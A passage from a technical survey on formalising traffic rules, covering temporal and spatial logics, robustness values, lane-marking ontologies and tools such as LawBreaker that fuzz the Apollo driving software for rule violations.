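No threshold cleanly separated the lawful manoeuvres from the unlawful ones. Some drivers braked for a left-turning car that was far away, while others ignored one that was close. In the 341 cases where the turning vehicle went first, the 3.4-second limit wrongly flagged 9 turns and missed 42 that had endangered or disturbed the other vehicle. For the 767 lane changes, the researchers chose a line that wrongly flagged 160 and missed 8. They accepted this false-positive rate of 24%, although they wanted the program for law enforcement and said false accusations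 should be rare. The rate could be more acceptable for finding faults during development than for fining drivers.

The thresholds also change with the method. The same group's 2022 version used the same highway dataset but required a fixed gap of 14 metres to the vehicle behind and at least 2.3 seconds to collision. If a car moves into a lane 20 metres ahead of a vehicle that is 5 m/s faster, the time to collision is 4 seconds, so the lane change passes the 2022 check. The 2024 formula requires 30.6 metres in this case, which makes the same lane change a violation.

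### Do thresholds from human driving legalise common violations?

If a program learns what the law allows from ordinary drivers, a bad habit that most of them share could become the standard. This risk applies to the 6-second limit, which Yu and colleagues chose because 99% of the complete lane changes in their data spent no longer than that on the line. If Chinese drivers habitually straddled lines for 10 seconds, the same method would have produced a limit of at least 10 seconds. The limit of 1.8 seconds to the vehicle ahead also reflects what most drivers do, and the program found only 14 violations of it in 3,729 lane changes.

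"No Changes" is a better principle because it measures the effect on others. A manoeuvre that makes others brake counts against the driver even if it is common. The program flagged 19% of lane changes for leaving too little room behind, though some of these are probably false alarms, given the error rate above. Habit can still influence the result, because drivers who are used to others cutting in may no longer brake for it, and cutting in will then appear in the data to disturb nobody.

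Where the law gives a number, Yu and colleagues used it, however often drivers broke the rule. The program reported 95% of the monitored highway vehicles for violating speed limits, mostly by driving too slowly, and 84% for following too closely. At the junctions, it recorded vehicles running a red light in 4% of cases. If the researchers had instead chosen a following distance that 99% of drivers kept, nearly all of the following-distance violations would have disappeared.

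A violation rate of 95% may also mean that the rule was encoded wrongly. Esterle and colleagues, who also ran their rules on recorded traffic, warn that a rate close to 100% probably indicates such an error. In their own data, about one lane change in four left an unsafe distance to the vehicle behind, which is high but believable. The Chinese highway recordings include a lot of congestion. One car was travelling at 55.5 km/h, 19.7 metres behind the next, in a lane with a minimum speed of 100 km/h. If the car ahead was moving at a similar speed, a car going 100 km/h would have closed the gap in about 1.6 seconds. The driver could not safely reach the minimum speed, and the rule as encoded has no exception for slow traffic. German law has one, because it forbids driving slowly enough to impede traffic only if the driver does so "without good reason". A programmer encoding that law would have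 to decide what counts as a good reason.

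## How do formal logics express traffic rules?

Once a programmer has decided what a rule's words mean, the rule still needs a form that a program can evaluate over a whole drive. Many rules depend on order or timing. For example, a car must stop before it enters a junction with a stop sign, and it must move back to the right after it overtakes. Temporal logic is a formal language for such conditions. It combines "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then" with operators that refer to other moments in the trace:

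| Operator | When the statement is true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always | The condition holds now and at every later moment | Always, the speed is at most 50 km/h |
| eventually | The condition holds now or at some later moment | Eventually, the car is at its destination |
| until | One condition holds until another becomes true | The car stands still until the light is green |
| next | The condition holds in the next frame | In the next frame, the car is past the stop line |
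| once | The condition held at some earlier moment | Once, the car stood still |

### Linear, metric and signal temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) uses these operators without a clock. It can express that a car stops before it enters a junction, but "eventually" may mean one second later or ten minutes later.

Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits. The 6-second limit that Yu and colleagues chose for driving on a lane line then becomes a short formula:

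always (eventually within 6 seconds, the car is off the line)

A car that straddles the line for 8 seconds breaks this rule because it is never clear of the line during the 6 seconds after first touching it. A programmer could imitate the time limit in LTL by chaining "next" operators, but at ten frames per second that takes 60 of them, and the formula would be wrong for a recording with a different frame rate.

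In both of these logics, the basic statements are simply true or false, so separate code has to decide in each frame whether "the car is off the line" holds. Signal temporal logic (STL) works directly with measured quantities, so the basic statement can be "the distance to the line is above zero". Maler and Nickovic introduced STL in 2004 for monitoring continuous signals. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites their paper and Koymans's earlier one on MTL.

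### Robustness values

Because STL keeps the numbers, it can also give a robustness value, which measures by how much a trace satisfies a formula (positive) or breaks it (negative). The calculation replaces each part of the formula with simple arithmetic:

- "x is above c" becomes x − c, and "x is below c" becomes c − x.
- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
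- "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

The five-row trace from the first section has a speed limit of 13.89 m/s. The last column applies a more lenient rule, which allows the car to exceed the limit if its speed drops back below the limit within half a second.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Limit minus speed (m/s) | Best value within the next 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
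| 0.0 | 13.0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 14.2 | −0.31 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 13.8 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 2.0 | 13.4 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The robustness value for "always, the speed is below the limit" is the minimum of the third column, −0.31 m/s, so the car fails by about 1 km/h. The value for "always, eventually within half a second, the speed is below the limit" is the minimum of the last column, 0.09 m/s, so the car just passes.

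Manas and colleagues consider robustness useful for vague duties such as keeping a "sufficient" distance, because it gives a margin. But somebody still has to choose the threshold from which that margin is measured. Units can also cause trouble. If a rule requires a safe speed and a safe distance, the robustness of "and" is the smaller of two numbers, one in metres per second and the other in metres. Scaling each quantity first helps, as it does for the fuzzing score that added distances of very different sizes.

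### The distance test as a formula

The test for illegal lines corresponds to one of the simplest possible STL formulas:

always (the distance to the line is above zero)

If s is the signed distance, which becomes negative as the car's box extends over the line, the robustness value is the smallest s in the drive. With several lines, the formula joins one such condition per line with "and", so the program takes the minimum over the lines as well. The ordinary distance cannot fall below zero, which gives:

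D = max(0, robustness value)

The car with one corner 22 centimetres over the line has a robustness value of −0.22 metres and D = 0. For a car whose closest distance to the line is 5 centimetres, both are 0.05 metres. The equation fails for a car that reaches the oncoming lane without touching the line, because D is then positive but s is negative.

Once the test has this form, a tester can change it without new geometric calculations. The formula "always, eventually within 1 second, the signed distance is above zero", for example, allows contacts shorter than 1 second. Of the three invented drives compared earlier, the 0.3-second brush and the 0.8-second clip would pass, and the 6 seconds of overtaking would fail.

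### The lane-marking rule with one exception

California lets drivers cross double yellow lines to turn left into a driveway. Let p be the distance in metres by which the front of the car is inside a driveway on the left, counted as negative while the car is still outside. A rule with this exception could be:

always (s is above zero, or eventually within 3 seconds, p is above zero)

In other words, if the car is over the line, it has to reach a driveway within 3 seconds. The 3-second limit is invented, since the statute gives none. In the first drive below, the car turns into a driveway. In the second, it pulls out around a parked van, returns to its lane, and ends 10 metres from the nearest driveway.

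| Time (s) | Driveway: s | Driveway: p | Driveway: value | Van: s | Van: p | Van: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | −4.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | −40 | 0.7 |
| 1 | −0.6 | −2.9 | 1.5 | −0.6 | −30 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −3.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.9 | −20 | −0.9 |
| 3 | −5.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | −10 | 0.4 |

Each value is the larger of s in that row and the largest p within the next 3 seconds. The smallest value for the first drive is 1.5 metres, so the car passes. For the second drive it is −0.9 metres, so the car fails, having crossed the marking by 0.9 metres. The plain distance test gives D = 0 for both drives and fails both cars.

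The formula has two weaknesses. If the recording of the first drive stopped at 2 seconds, the car would not yet be in the driveway, and a lawful turn would fail by 0.5 metres. The checker therefore needs a rule for unfinished manoeuvres, such as returning "undecided". The second weakness is a loophole. A car could overtake across the line, return to its lane and then turn into a driveway, all within 3 seconds, and the turn would excuse the overtaking. "Until" closes it:

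always (s is above zero, or s stays below zero until, within 3 seconds, p is above zero)

The car must now stay over the line from the moment it crosses until it reaches the driveway. The first drive still passes, though its robustness value drops to 0.6 metres, and the drive that exploits the loophole fails. Under both versions, a driver who waits across the line for 10 seconds while pedestrians pass the driveway also fails, so the tester may prefer to drop the time limit.

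### Overtaking rules in a proof assistant

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, encoded part of the German overtaking rules in LTL. They divide the work into two steps. Codification turns a legal sentence into a formula whose terms are still undefined, and concretisation defines those terms by positions and speeds. The duty not to endanger traffic behind when pulling out becomes:

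always (if the car is beginning to overtake, it has a safe distance to the vehicle behind)

Overtaking begins when the car first touches the line between the lanes and ends when it is completely back in its original lane. The program detects these moments by testing whether all four corners of the car's rectangle are inside a lane and whether any side crosses a lane boundary. The box test uses much the same geometry, but here touching the line marks the start of a manoeuvre and is not itself a violation.

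Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Rizaldi and colleagues used it to prove that important parts of their code match the definitions. For example, they proved that their check for whether two line segments meet is always correct. A proof like this would expose a box test that measured only from the car's corners and missed a line running through the car. It cannot show that a definition interprets the law correctly, and it doesn't cover rounding errors, because the researchers ran the generated code with ordinary floating-point numbers.

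They tried the rules on one simulated overtaking manoeuvre, which an existing trajectory planner had produced. The car satisfied every rule except the one for moving back "as soon as possible":

always (the car starts to merge back if and only if it has a safe distance for returning)

The car merged safely, but later than it could have. Under the paper's assumptions of equal brakes and a 1-second reaction time, a car at 16.7 m/s can safely return once it is about 1.4 metres ahead of a vehicle at 11.1 m/s. If the car kept its initial speed, it had that gap after roughly 4.5 seconds, but it didn't touch the line again until 7.3 seconds.

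The formula also seems too strict. Merging is true only at the moment the car touches the line on its way back, but the distance normally stays safe afterwards. Even a driver who returned at the first safe moment would then violate the "if and only if". Rizaldi and colleagues show that the car passes a weaker version, "if the car merges, the distance is safe", which Esterle and colleagues later used. Rizaldi and colleagues also mention that signal temporal logic could relax the rule by giving the driver some time to return.

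### Rules for dual carriageways

Esterle and colleagues write every rule in the same form, "always (if the premise holds, the conclusion holds)", and put negated exceptions into the premise. Their rule for lane changes is:

always (if the car is crossing a lane boundary, it has a safe distance to the vehicle behind)

This rule treats dashed and solid lines alike, because the paper leaves out lane markings. A car that crosses a solid line with plenty of room behind it therefore satisfies the rule.

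A software library turns each formula into an automaton, a small state machine that processes the trace frame by frame and stores only what it needs for the verdict. The researchers ran these automata on recordings of a German and a Chinese merging area from INTERACTION, a public traffic dataset. About 1% of vehicles in the German recording and more than 2% in the Chinese one broke the rule for merging in turn.

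An "if ... then" rule is true whenever its premise is false, so a car that never changes lanes always obeys the lane-change rule. Violations of that rule therefore make up a very small share of the whole recording. The rate of about one unsafe lane change in four, mentioned earlier, appears only when the researchers divide violations by the time cars spent changing lanes. A report on any rule of this form should therefore include how often the premise was true.

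### Rules for German interstates

Time limits matter more in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020). They wrote nine rules for German motorways in MTL, based on the German regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Before writing a formula, they put each rule into precise ordinary language so that lawyers could review it. One rule requires a safe distance to the vehicle ahead but gives the driver 3 seconds to restore it after another car cuts in, a time limit that LTL cannot express directly.

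None of the nine rules forbids crossing a solid line. Markings do appear in the rule against driving faster than traffic to the left, which in words is:

always (if a vehicle is to the left and the ego vehicle is faster, then at least one of these holds:

- the other vehicle is in a queue, slow traffic or congestion, and the ego vehicle is only slightly faster;
- a broad lane marking separates the two vehicles;
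- the ego vehicle is on an access ramp, and the other vehicle is on the main carriageway and not in a queue, slow traffic or congestion)

"Slightly faster" means less than 20 km/h faster. A vehicle is in a queue if at least three vehicles ahead of it in the same lane are travelling at 60 km/h or less. To check for a broad marking, the program looks up the type of each line between the vehicles. This check wouldn't work with Apollo's marking types, which distinguish colours and patterns but not widths.

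The researchers tested eight of the rules on more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, mostly from highD, a dataset filmed by drone above German motorways.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance to the vehicle ahead | 62.92% |
| Speed limits | 77.92% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.93% |
| Not driving faster than traffic on the left | 99.17% |
| Not impeding traffic | 99.79% |
| No stopping | 100% |
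| No U-turns or reversing | 100% |
| Emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All eight together | 36.56% |

The three perfect scores show that the formulas raise no false alarms in ordinary traffic, but not that they catch violations, because no vehicle in the data stopped, turned round or failed to form an emergency lane. A formula that was always true would also have scored 100%. The ninth rule, on making room for vehicles joining the motorway, didn't apply because the recordings contained no access ramps. The researchers demonstrated it in a separate scenario, where its formula correctly identified the one car that ignored a joining vehicle.

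The score for safe distance is low even though the required gap is short. With the paper's values, two cars at 108 km/h need only 11 metres between them, because the formula assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. That may suit a computer, but a realistic reaction time for the human drivers in the recordings would require longer gaps and lower the score further.

### Stop lines at intersections

In 2022 the same group extended the method to junctions. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, encoded five rules, including this one for stop signs:

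always (if the car is passing the stop line at a stop sign and no working traffic light controls the junction, then once, for 3 seconds, the line was in front of the car and the car stood still)

"The line was in front" means the line was ahead of the vehicle and less than 1 metre away. "Passing" means the line was in front in one frame but not in the next. "Standing still" means a speed of at most 0.1 m/s, to allow for measurement errors.

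The researchers tested the five rules on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users in total. At two German junctions from the inD drone dataset, about 90% of vehicles complied with the stop-sign rule. The researchers call this low, since most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign and so complied automatically. The violators mostly rolled through slowly or stopped on or just beyond the line. In simulated traffic, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mainly by stopping slightly too late.

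The stop-sign formula would give wrong verdicts in some situations outside these tests:

- A driver who waits 1.5 metres before the line and then drives on fails, because the line was too far away to count as "in front" during the wait.
- At ten frames per second, a car faster than 10 m/s moves more than 1 metre between frames. It can jump from more than 1 metre before the line to beyond it, so the program never registers that it passed the line, and a car that ignored the stop sign passes.
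- If a recording contained two stop signs, a stop at the first would satisfy "once" at the second as well. The paper avoids this by assuming only one intersection in each scenario.

The first two errors come from the 1-metre threshold inside a term, and the third comes from the temporal operator. A reviewer who reads only the formula would probably approve it. Short artificial traces with known verdicts would expose all three errors. The researchers built test scenarios by hand for every rule, because recorded traffic may not contain the relevant situations.

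### Exceptions, permissions and duties

Esterle and colleagues put exceptions before the "then", whereas the interstate rule about traffic on the left lists them after it. Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, also add them to the conclusion. They start from a rule in MTL that a car at a red light must be stopped with the stop line in front of it. With an exception for emergency vehicles, the rule becomes:

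always (if the car is at an intersection and the light is red, then either the stop line is in front and the car is stopped, or a priority vehicle is behind and the car crosses the stop line)

An exception that only lifts a ban can go in either the condition or the conclusion of a rule without changing the verdicts. "If P and not E, then C" is true in exactly the same cases as "if P, then C or E", where E is the exception. Putting the exception in the conclusion lets the programmer leave the original condition unchanged.

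Manas and Paschke tested two exceptions, the one above and a duty to stop for a pedestrian on a crossing even when the light is green. For each, they used one scenario in which the car acted on the exception and another that they altered by hand so that it didn't. In the altered emergency scenario, the car stays behind the stop line and the priority vehicle hits it. Manas and Paschke count this as a violation. But the car satisfies the printed formula if it is stopped close enough behind the line, because the first half of the "either ... or" is then true, so the formula permits the car to make way but doesn't require it.

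A second formula would require the car to cross the line within a few seconds whenever a priority vehicle is waiting behind it at a red light and crossing is safe. The paper's checks took about 2.7 seconds per rule on average. That is acceptable for checks after a test but too slow for monitoring on the road, so Manas and Paschke suggest running them only when, for example, a priority vehicle is present.

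Deontic logic makes the difference between permissions and duties explicit, with separate operators for "obligatory", "forbidden" and "permitted". Defeasible logic deals with exceptions. A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule defeats it, so a programmer could encode California's rule in three lines:

1. If the line is double yellow, driving to the left of it is forbidden.
2. If the car is turning left into a driveway, driving to the left of the line is permitted.
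3. Rule 2 defeats rule 1.

Adding an exception takes a new rule and a new ranking, but no changes to the existing rules. Legislatures write exceptions in a similar way, so a lawyer can more easily compare the encoding with the statute. Another program still has to establish from the trace that the car is turning into a driveway, because the logic itself doesn't take measurements.

Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues combined the two logics to encode overtaking rules in Queensland, Australia. According to Manas and Paschke, this encoding covers only written rules and leaves out the informal customs that drivers learn from experience. That omission limits its use in a planner but hardly matters for checking legal compliance. Standard defeasible deontic logic has no built-in way to represent time, but *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025), a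 survey, lists a newer variant that does.

*SafeAuto* (2025) uses first-order logic, which combines statements about objects and their properties, without temporal operators. One of its examples is the Californian rule for double yellow lines, with its exceptions. Its terms include actions such as changing to the left lane or passing on the left. These actions are explicit in a planner, but a test oracle would have to infer them from the car's movement.

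Sartor and colleagues also write rules without temporal operators, in Logical English. They want one text that people can read and vehicles can execute, so that nobody has to maintain separate legal and software versions. Logical English runs on Prolog, a programming language in which a program derives conclusions from facts and rules. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) also describes how to translate traffic rules into Prolog.

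### Spatial logics for the layout of the road

Temporal logic has no built-in notion of "ahead", "beside" or "gap". The programmer hides these relations inside terms, and a reviewer can't see them in the formula. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, compare the two approaches on rules from the British Highway Code. Under rule 171, a driver who meets a stop sign and a solid white line at a junction has to stop before crossing the line, then wait for a safe gap. An earlier LTL version is roughly:

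if the junction has a stop sign, always (the car stops until there is a safe gap, and the gap lasts until the car enters)

The spatial-logic version of the rule omits the white line and the requirement to stop behind it. An operator called "chop" divides the road ahead into consecutive stretches, so a formula can describe the space that the car occupies, followed by free space, followed by a stop sign. A safe gap is free space at least as long as the car. This definition is clearly too simple for real traffic, since a gap one car long is useless if the next vehicle is approaching at 50 km/h.

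The spatial formulas describe a single moment, so Alves and Schwammberger (2022), in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, represent time with timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks. In their diagram for rule 171, the car can leave its state at the junction only after it has registered both the stop sign and the solid white line, and it can enter only if there is a safe gap. The diagram does not yet include the act of stopping, so it cannot be used to detect a car that crosses the line without stopping. Neither paper tests its rules on recorded traffic.

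Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, put space and time into one language for highway driving. They divide the road into a grid and add the operators "front", "back", "left" and "right", each of which moves the viewpoint by one cell. Names refer to the positions of particular vehicles. If a programmer labelled the cells of the opposite carriageway "oncoming", the rule against driving there would be:

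always (at the position of the ego vehicle, not oncoming)

This formula would catch a car that turned straight into the oncoming lane. But a car is either in a cell or not, so the logic cannot distinguish a 5-centimetre crossing from a half-metre one. The researchers use the grid for a different task, searching through possible movements of several vehicles, and tested their algorithms on following, crossing, overtaking and platooning (driving in a close convoy). They recommend the method for offline work such as generating test cases.

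### Ontologies of lane markings

All of these formulas take the type of line as given. A program can determine the type with the help of an ontology, which in computing is a structured list of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. In *A Concept to Support AI Models by Using Ontologies*, Grabowski and Wang built one from the German technical specification for lane markings. They separate what a marking looks like from what it is for and where it may occur. The same form can serve several purposes. A thin solid line, for example, can mark the edge of a lane, a road, a cycle lane or a parking space.

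The ontology can use a marking's surroundings to decide between its possible meanings. In the researchers' example, 1-metre dashes with 2-metre gaps mark the edge of a cycle lane, while 3-metre dashes with 6-metre gaps separate ordinary urban lanes. Both patterns have the same ratio of dash to gap, so a camera could easily confuse them. One of the ontology's rules classifies a marking as a cycle guiding line if there is a cycle lane to its right.

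An ontology like this could help select the illegal lines for the distance test. In Taiwan, a double yellow line can have two meanings. The ontology could record both and use other facts to choose between them, if the map contained those facts. It can't detect a violation on its own because it doesn't represent the order of events.

Grabowski and Wang report reasoning times below 100 milliseconds for simple look-ups but over 10 seconds for the cycle-lane example, mainly because they built on a large general traffic ontology with more than 2,000 logical statements. Ten seconds is far too long for a moving car but would matter much less for labelling a map once before testing. The specification they used dates from 1980 and was revised in 1993, and a newer document replaced its motorway part in 2019. An ontology for another country would need that country's own specification.

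### Comparing the logics

| Family | Main strength | Checking a recorded drive | Closeness to legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | Order of events | Easy, gives pass or fail | Fairly close for short "if ... then" rules |
| Metric temporal logic | Order and time limits | Easy, gives pass or fail | Similar, with time limits the law often lacks |
| Signal temporal logic | Time limits and measured quantities | Easy, also gives a margin | Less close, because thresholds appear in the formula |
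| Spatial logics | Road layout and gaps | Harder, the trace must first be fitted to a simplified road | Close for rules about position |
| Defeasible and deontic logics | Exceptions, permissions and duties | Needs another program to extract the facts | Closest |
| Ontologies | Types and meanings of markings | Classifies lines but cannot judge a manoeuvre | Close to technical standards |

Writing a traffic rule as a formula is easy only if its terms are already defined. In the work on German roads, the definitions take up far more space than the formulas and contain most of the thresholds.

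Manas and Paschke prefer MTL partly because, unlike first-order logic in general, it is decidable on finite traces, meaning that a program can always reach an answer. Decidability matters little when a program only evaluates one formula on one recording, but it matters more when a developer checks whether any drive could satisfy a set of rules, for example to find two rules that contradict each other.

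Signal temporal logic is probably the best base for checking for lane-marking violations after a test. It includes the distance test, handles exceptions and time limits, and gives a number that a fuzzer can use to search for violations. Planners can use it too. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies it to driving when the car cannot satisfy every rule. A list of defeasible rules would be easier for lawyers to review, and an ontology could supply the line types. A project that used all three would have to keep them consistent, since adding an exception to the legal version doesn't change the verdict until somebody also updates the formula.

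## How are whole traffic codes used to test driving software?

LawBreaker is the best example to study in detail because several later tools reuse its formulas. It has a language for writing traffic rules, a program that checks whether a trace obeys them, and a fuzzer that searches for scenarios in which the driving software breaks them. Sun and colleagues applied it to the 24 Chinese rules that a simulator could test.

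### Rules from the driver's seat

Traffic law speaks of the light ahead, whichever light that happens to be. A specification tied to a map has to identify the light by its ID and give the position of the stop line, so the tester must rewrite it for every junction. Sun and colleagues describe this problem in AVUnit, an existing language for test scenarios with its own way of writing pass conditions. They kept AVUnit for describing the scenarios but wrote the rules in a new language, whose variables describe what a driver would notice:

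| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| trafficLightAhead.color | The colour of the light that applies to the car |
| stoplineAhead(n) | A stop line lies within distance n ahead |
| currentLane.side | The side of the road that the car's lane is on |
| NPCLeft | The vehicle to the left of the car |
| PriorityPedsAhead | A pedestrian with right of way is ahead |

A rule written with these variables works on any map, but the program still needs the map to compute their values. To set the last variable, for example, it computes the area in front of the car from the car's position and direction, looks for a pedestrian there, and uses the distance to the nearest crosswalk to estimate whether the pedestrian is likely to cross. A separate setting specifies whether drivers sit on the left or the right. The researchers also encoded Singapore's traffic rules.

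However, one mistake in the code behind a variable affects every rule that uses it. *μDrive* (2024), a paper on letting users adjust how Apollo drives, reports that LawBreaker missed some violations because its code doesn't support complex right-of-way checks at intersections. This gap may be part of the reason LawBreaker found no violations of the priority rules in Article 52.

### The yellow-light rule, line by line

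Under Article 38, vehicles that have already crossed the stop line when the light is yellow can continue. LawBreaker's version, put into words, has three lines:

1. If the light ahead is yellow, and the car is at the stop line or its lane number is 0, its speed must exceed 0.5 km/h at some point within the next 2 time steps.
2. If the light ahead is yellow, a stop line is within 3.5 metres, the car has not reached it, and its lane number is above 0, its speed must fall below 0.5 km/h at some point within the next 3 time steps.
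3. Lines 1 and 2 must hold at every moment of the drive.

Lane number 0 appears to mean that the car is inside the junction, where there are no numbered lanes.

Like LawBreaker's green-light rule, the first line turns a permission into a duty. A car that stays still beyond the stop line violates this rule, even if it is waiting for a queue to clear. The article sets no time limit, so Sun and colleagues chose 2 time steps, which users can change.

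The second line covers cars that should stop. The paper describes such a car as a safe distance from the stop line, but the formula applies when the stop line is at most 3.5 metres away. To stop within 3.5 metres from 30 km/h, a car would have to brake at 9.9 m/s², harder than in a typical emergency stop. A driver 3 metres from the stop line when the light changes will therefore usually fail. The article, as translated in the paper, makes no exception for this driver either, so the formula may match the text and still be a poor guide to good driving.

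The second line also doesn't specify where the car must stop, so a car that stops with its front wheels past the stop line satisfies it. And because the limit is in time steps, the time allowed depends on how long a step lasts. The car has 3 seconds to stop at one step per second, but only 0.3 seconds at ten steps per second.

LawBreaker found violations of both lines. In one test, Apollo had reached the stop line when the light turned yellow, but hesitated so long that it crossed on red. In another, it had room to stop but rushed through and had an accident.

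### Searching for every way to break a rule

A fuzzer that stops after the first violation of Article 38 might report the hesitation and never find the accident. LawBreaker therefore works out the different ways a formula can fail, then searches for each.

Take the rule "always, if a or b then c". The part after "always" is equivalent to "neither a nor b is true, or c is true". It fails at any moment when c is false and at least one of a and b is true, so there are two ways to break the rule:

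- Eventually, a is true and c is false.
- Eventually, b is true and c is false.

The first line of the yellow-light rule has this form, and the car can break it by standing at the stop line or inside the junction. The car can break the second line by driving on when it should stop. The rule therefore gives the fuzzer three targets.

The same method works for longer formulas. If a formula requires two conditions to hold, breaking either one violates it, so the program collects the ways to break each. If only one of the two has to hold, both must fail to violate the formula, so the program pairs every way of breaking the first with every way of breaking the second. The testable rules produce 82 targets in total.

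The search then breeds scenarios much as a farmer breeds animals, by keeping the most promising ones and combining them:

1. Generate 20 random scenarios and run them.
2. For each trace, compute a robustness value for every target not yet reached. If the value is zero or higher, the car has broken the rule in that way, so save the scenario and remove the target.
3. For each remaining target, keep the scenario with the highest value so far.
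4. Pick parents from these scenarios, favouring high values. Combine and alter them to produce new scenarios, and run those.
5. Repeat for 20 generations.

A positive robustness value means a violation here because each target describes a broken rule. Suppose the speed limit is 80 km/h. A drive with a top speed of 76 km/h scores −4, one that reaches 79 km/h scores −1, and one that reaches 85 km/h scores 5. The fuzzer will favor the second drive over the first for breeding, although both were legal.

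The fuzzer combines two scenarios by exchanging only values of the same kind, such as vehicle types. It never exchanges positions, since that could create impossible scenarios. It also randomly changes positions, speeds, the time of day, the weather, and the types of vehicles and pedestrians. Speeds and distances guide this search well. A condition that is only true or false, such as whether a vehicle with priority is ahead, probably guides it much less, because it doesn't show how close a scenario came to meeting the condition.

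### What LawBreaker found in Apollo 5.0 and 6.0

In 2022, Sun and colleagues compared LawBreaker with random testing on two versions of Apollo that are now old. They used three situations, with four runs of 420 drives each. The table gives the average number of targets reached, out of 82.

| Situation | Apollo 6.0, LawBreaker | Apollo 6.0, random | Apollo 5.0, LawBreaker | Apollo 5.0, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
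| T-junction with traffic lights | 25 | 21.25 | 23.5 | 21.25 |
| Overtaking stationary and slow vehicles | 25 | 20.25 | 16.25 | 14.75 |
| Intersection of two-way roads | 23.5 | 18.75 | 24.5 | 23.75 |

LawBreaker had the higher average every time, but the advantage on Apollo 5.0 was small. Individual runs varied a lot. At the T-junction, one random run on Apollo 6.0 reached 26 targets, more than two of the four LawBreaker runs did. Neither method reached a third of the 82 targets, though some are probably impossible in a given situation. For example, a scenario without a stationary vehicle can't test how the car overtakes one.

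Across all tests, Apollo broke 14 of the 24 rules. Version 6.0 broke all 14 and version 5.0 broke 12. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to a deep-learning model in version 6.0 that drives more aggressively. The dangerous behaviour included driving fast in heavy rain or fog, and misjudging the distance to a turning bus while overtaking it. Other violations were merely inefficient, such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle after the light had turned green.

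At least one of the 14 is hard to blame on Apollo's driving. Article 58 requires fog lights and hazard lights in fog, but according to the paper's list of variables, Apollo has no interface for either. Every drive in thick enough fog therefore breaks the rule.

The tests also produced 173 cases with accidents, 77 with Apollo 5.0 and 96 with 6.0. If each run used all 420 drives, that is about 1.5% and 1.9% of drives. The paper describes the violations as causing these accidents, but its table marks a rule whenever a drive includes both a violation of that rule and an accident. A crash in fog without fog lights therefore counts against Article 58 even if the lack of lights did not contribute to the crash.

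### Lane changes are covered, lane markings are not

The 24 rules include Article 44 on lane changes, Article 47 on overtaking and Article 57 on turn signals. Both versions of Apollo broke all three. None of the 24 restricts which lines a car may cross. Article 82, which bans driving on lane lines, is one of the highway rules that the simulator could not test.

LawBreaker's language would also need variables for the type of marking beside the car's lane and the car's distance from that marking. Its existing variables include the lane's number, side and direction. Without the new variables, LawBreaker would pass a drive with the left-turn fault that Cheng and colleagues found, unless the car also broke another rule.

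The language can already describe driving in the oncoming lane. To forbid it on a two-way road in China, a tester could write "always, outside junctions, the side of the current lane is right", with exceptions for lawful overtaking.

### Scores, database queries and boundary cases

An earlier language for test oracles does include a line rule. In *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles*, Evans, Soffa and Elbaum (2020) let the tester add points for good behaviour and subtract them for bad. In one example, the car loses a point each time it drives on a line for more than 3 seconds. It loses the same amount whether it stays on the line for 4 seconds or 40, though the tester could change this.

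They used the language to compare three existing sets of criteria: a course's grading rubric, the rules of a CARLA driving competition, and Apollo's own tests. They ranked the same 474 student programs under each set by average score over 30 runs. Two of the rankings agreed closely, but the third agreed only moderately with either. A program's rank therefore depends partly on which criteria are used.

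Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, turned rules from the British Highway Code into database queries. Their database stores the shapes of lanes and vehicles, and can measure distances and overlaps between them. At each time step it runs the relevant queries and returns pass or fail. The checks have four forms:

- An invariant must hold throughout the drive.
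- An execution condition must hold at a particular moment, such as when the car starts to overtake.
- A precondition must hold before that moment. For example, the car's indicator must have been on for 5 seconds when it crosses into an exit lane.
- A postcondition must hold afterwards. For example, a car that signals for an exit must then take it.

This design works much more directly with the map than LawBreaker does and would suit lane markings well. The box test is an invariant, and the Californian exception for driveways is a postcondition, because the car has to enter the driveway after it crosses the line. Harper and colleagues concentrate instead on overtaking, including whether the nearest oncoming vehicle is far enough away when the car enters the other lane. The same database can run in a simulator or in a car, where sensors supply the data.

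LawBreaker and these two designs can all fail a car in a situation that no driver could have handled. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) avoid this by calculating each starting position from the vehicles' braking and acceleration, so that the car always has at least one safe response. They divide driving into following a road, merging and crossing a junction. For each, they look for the point where the right decision changes from waiting to going.

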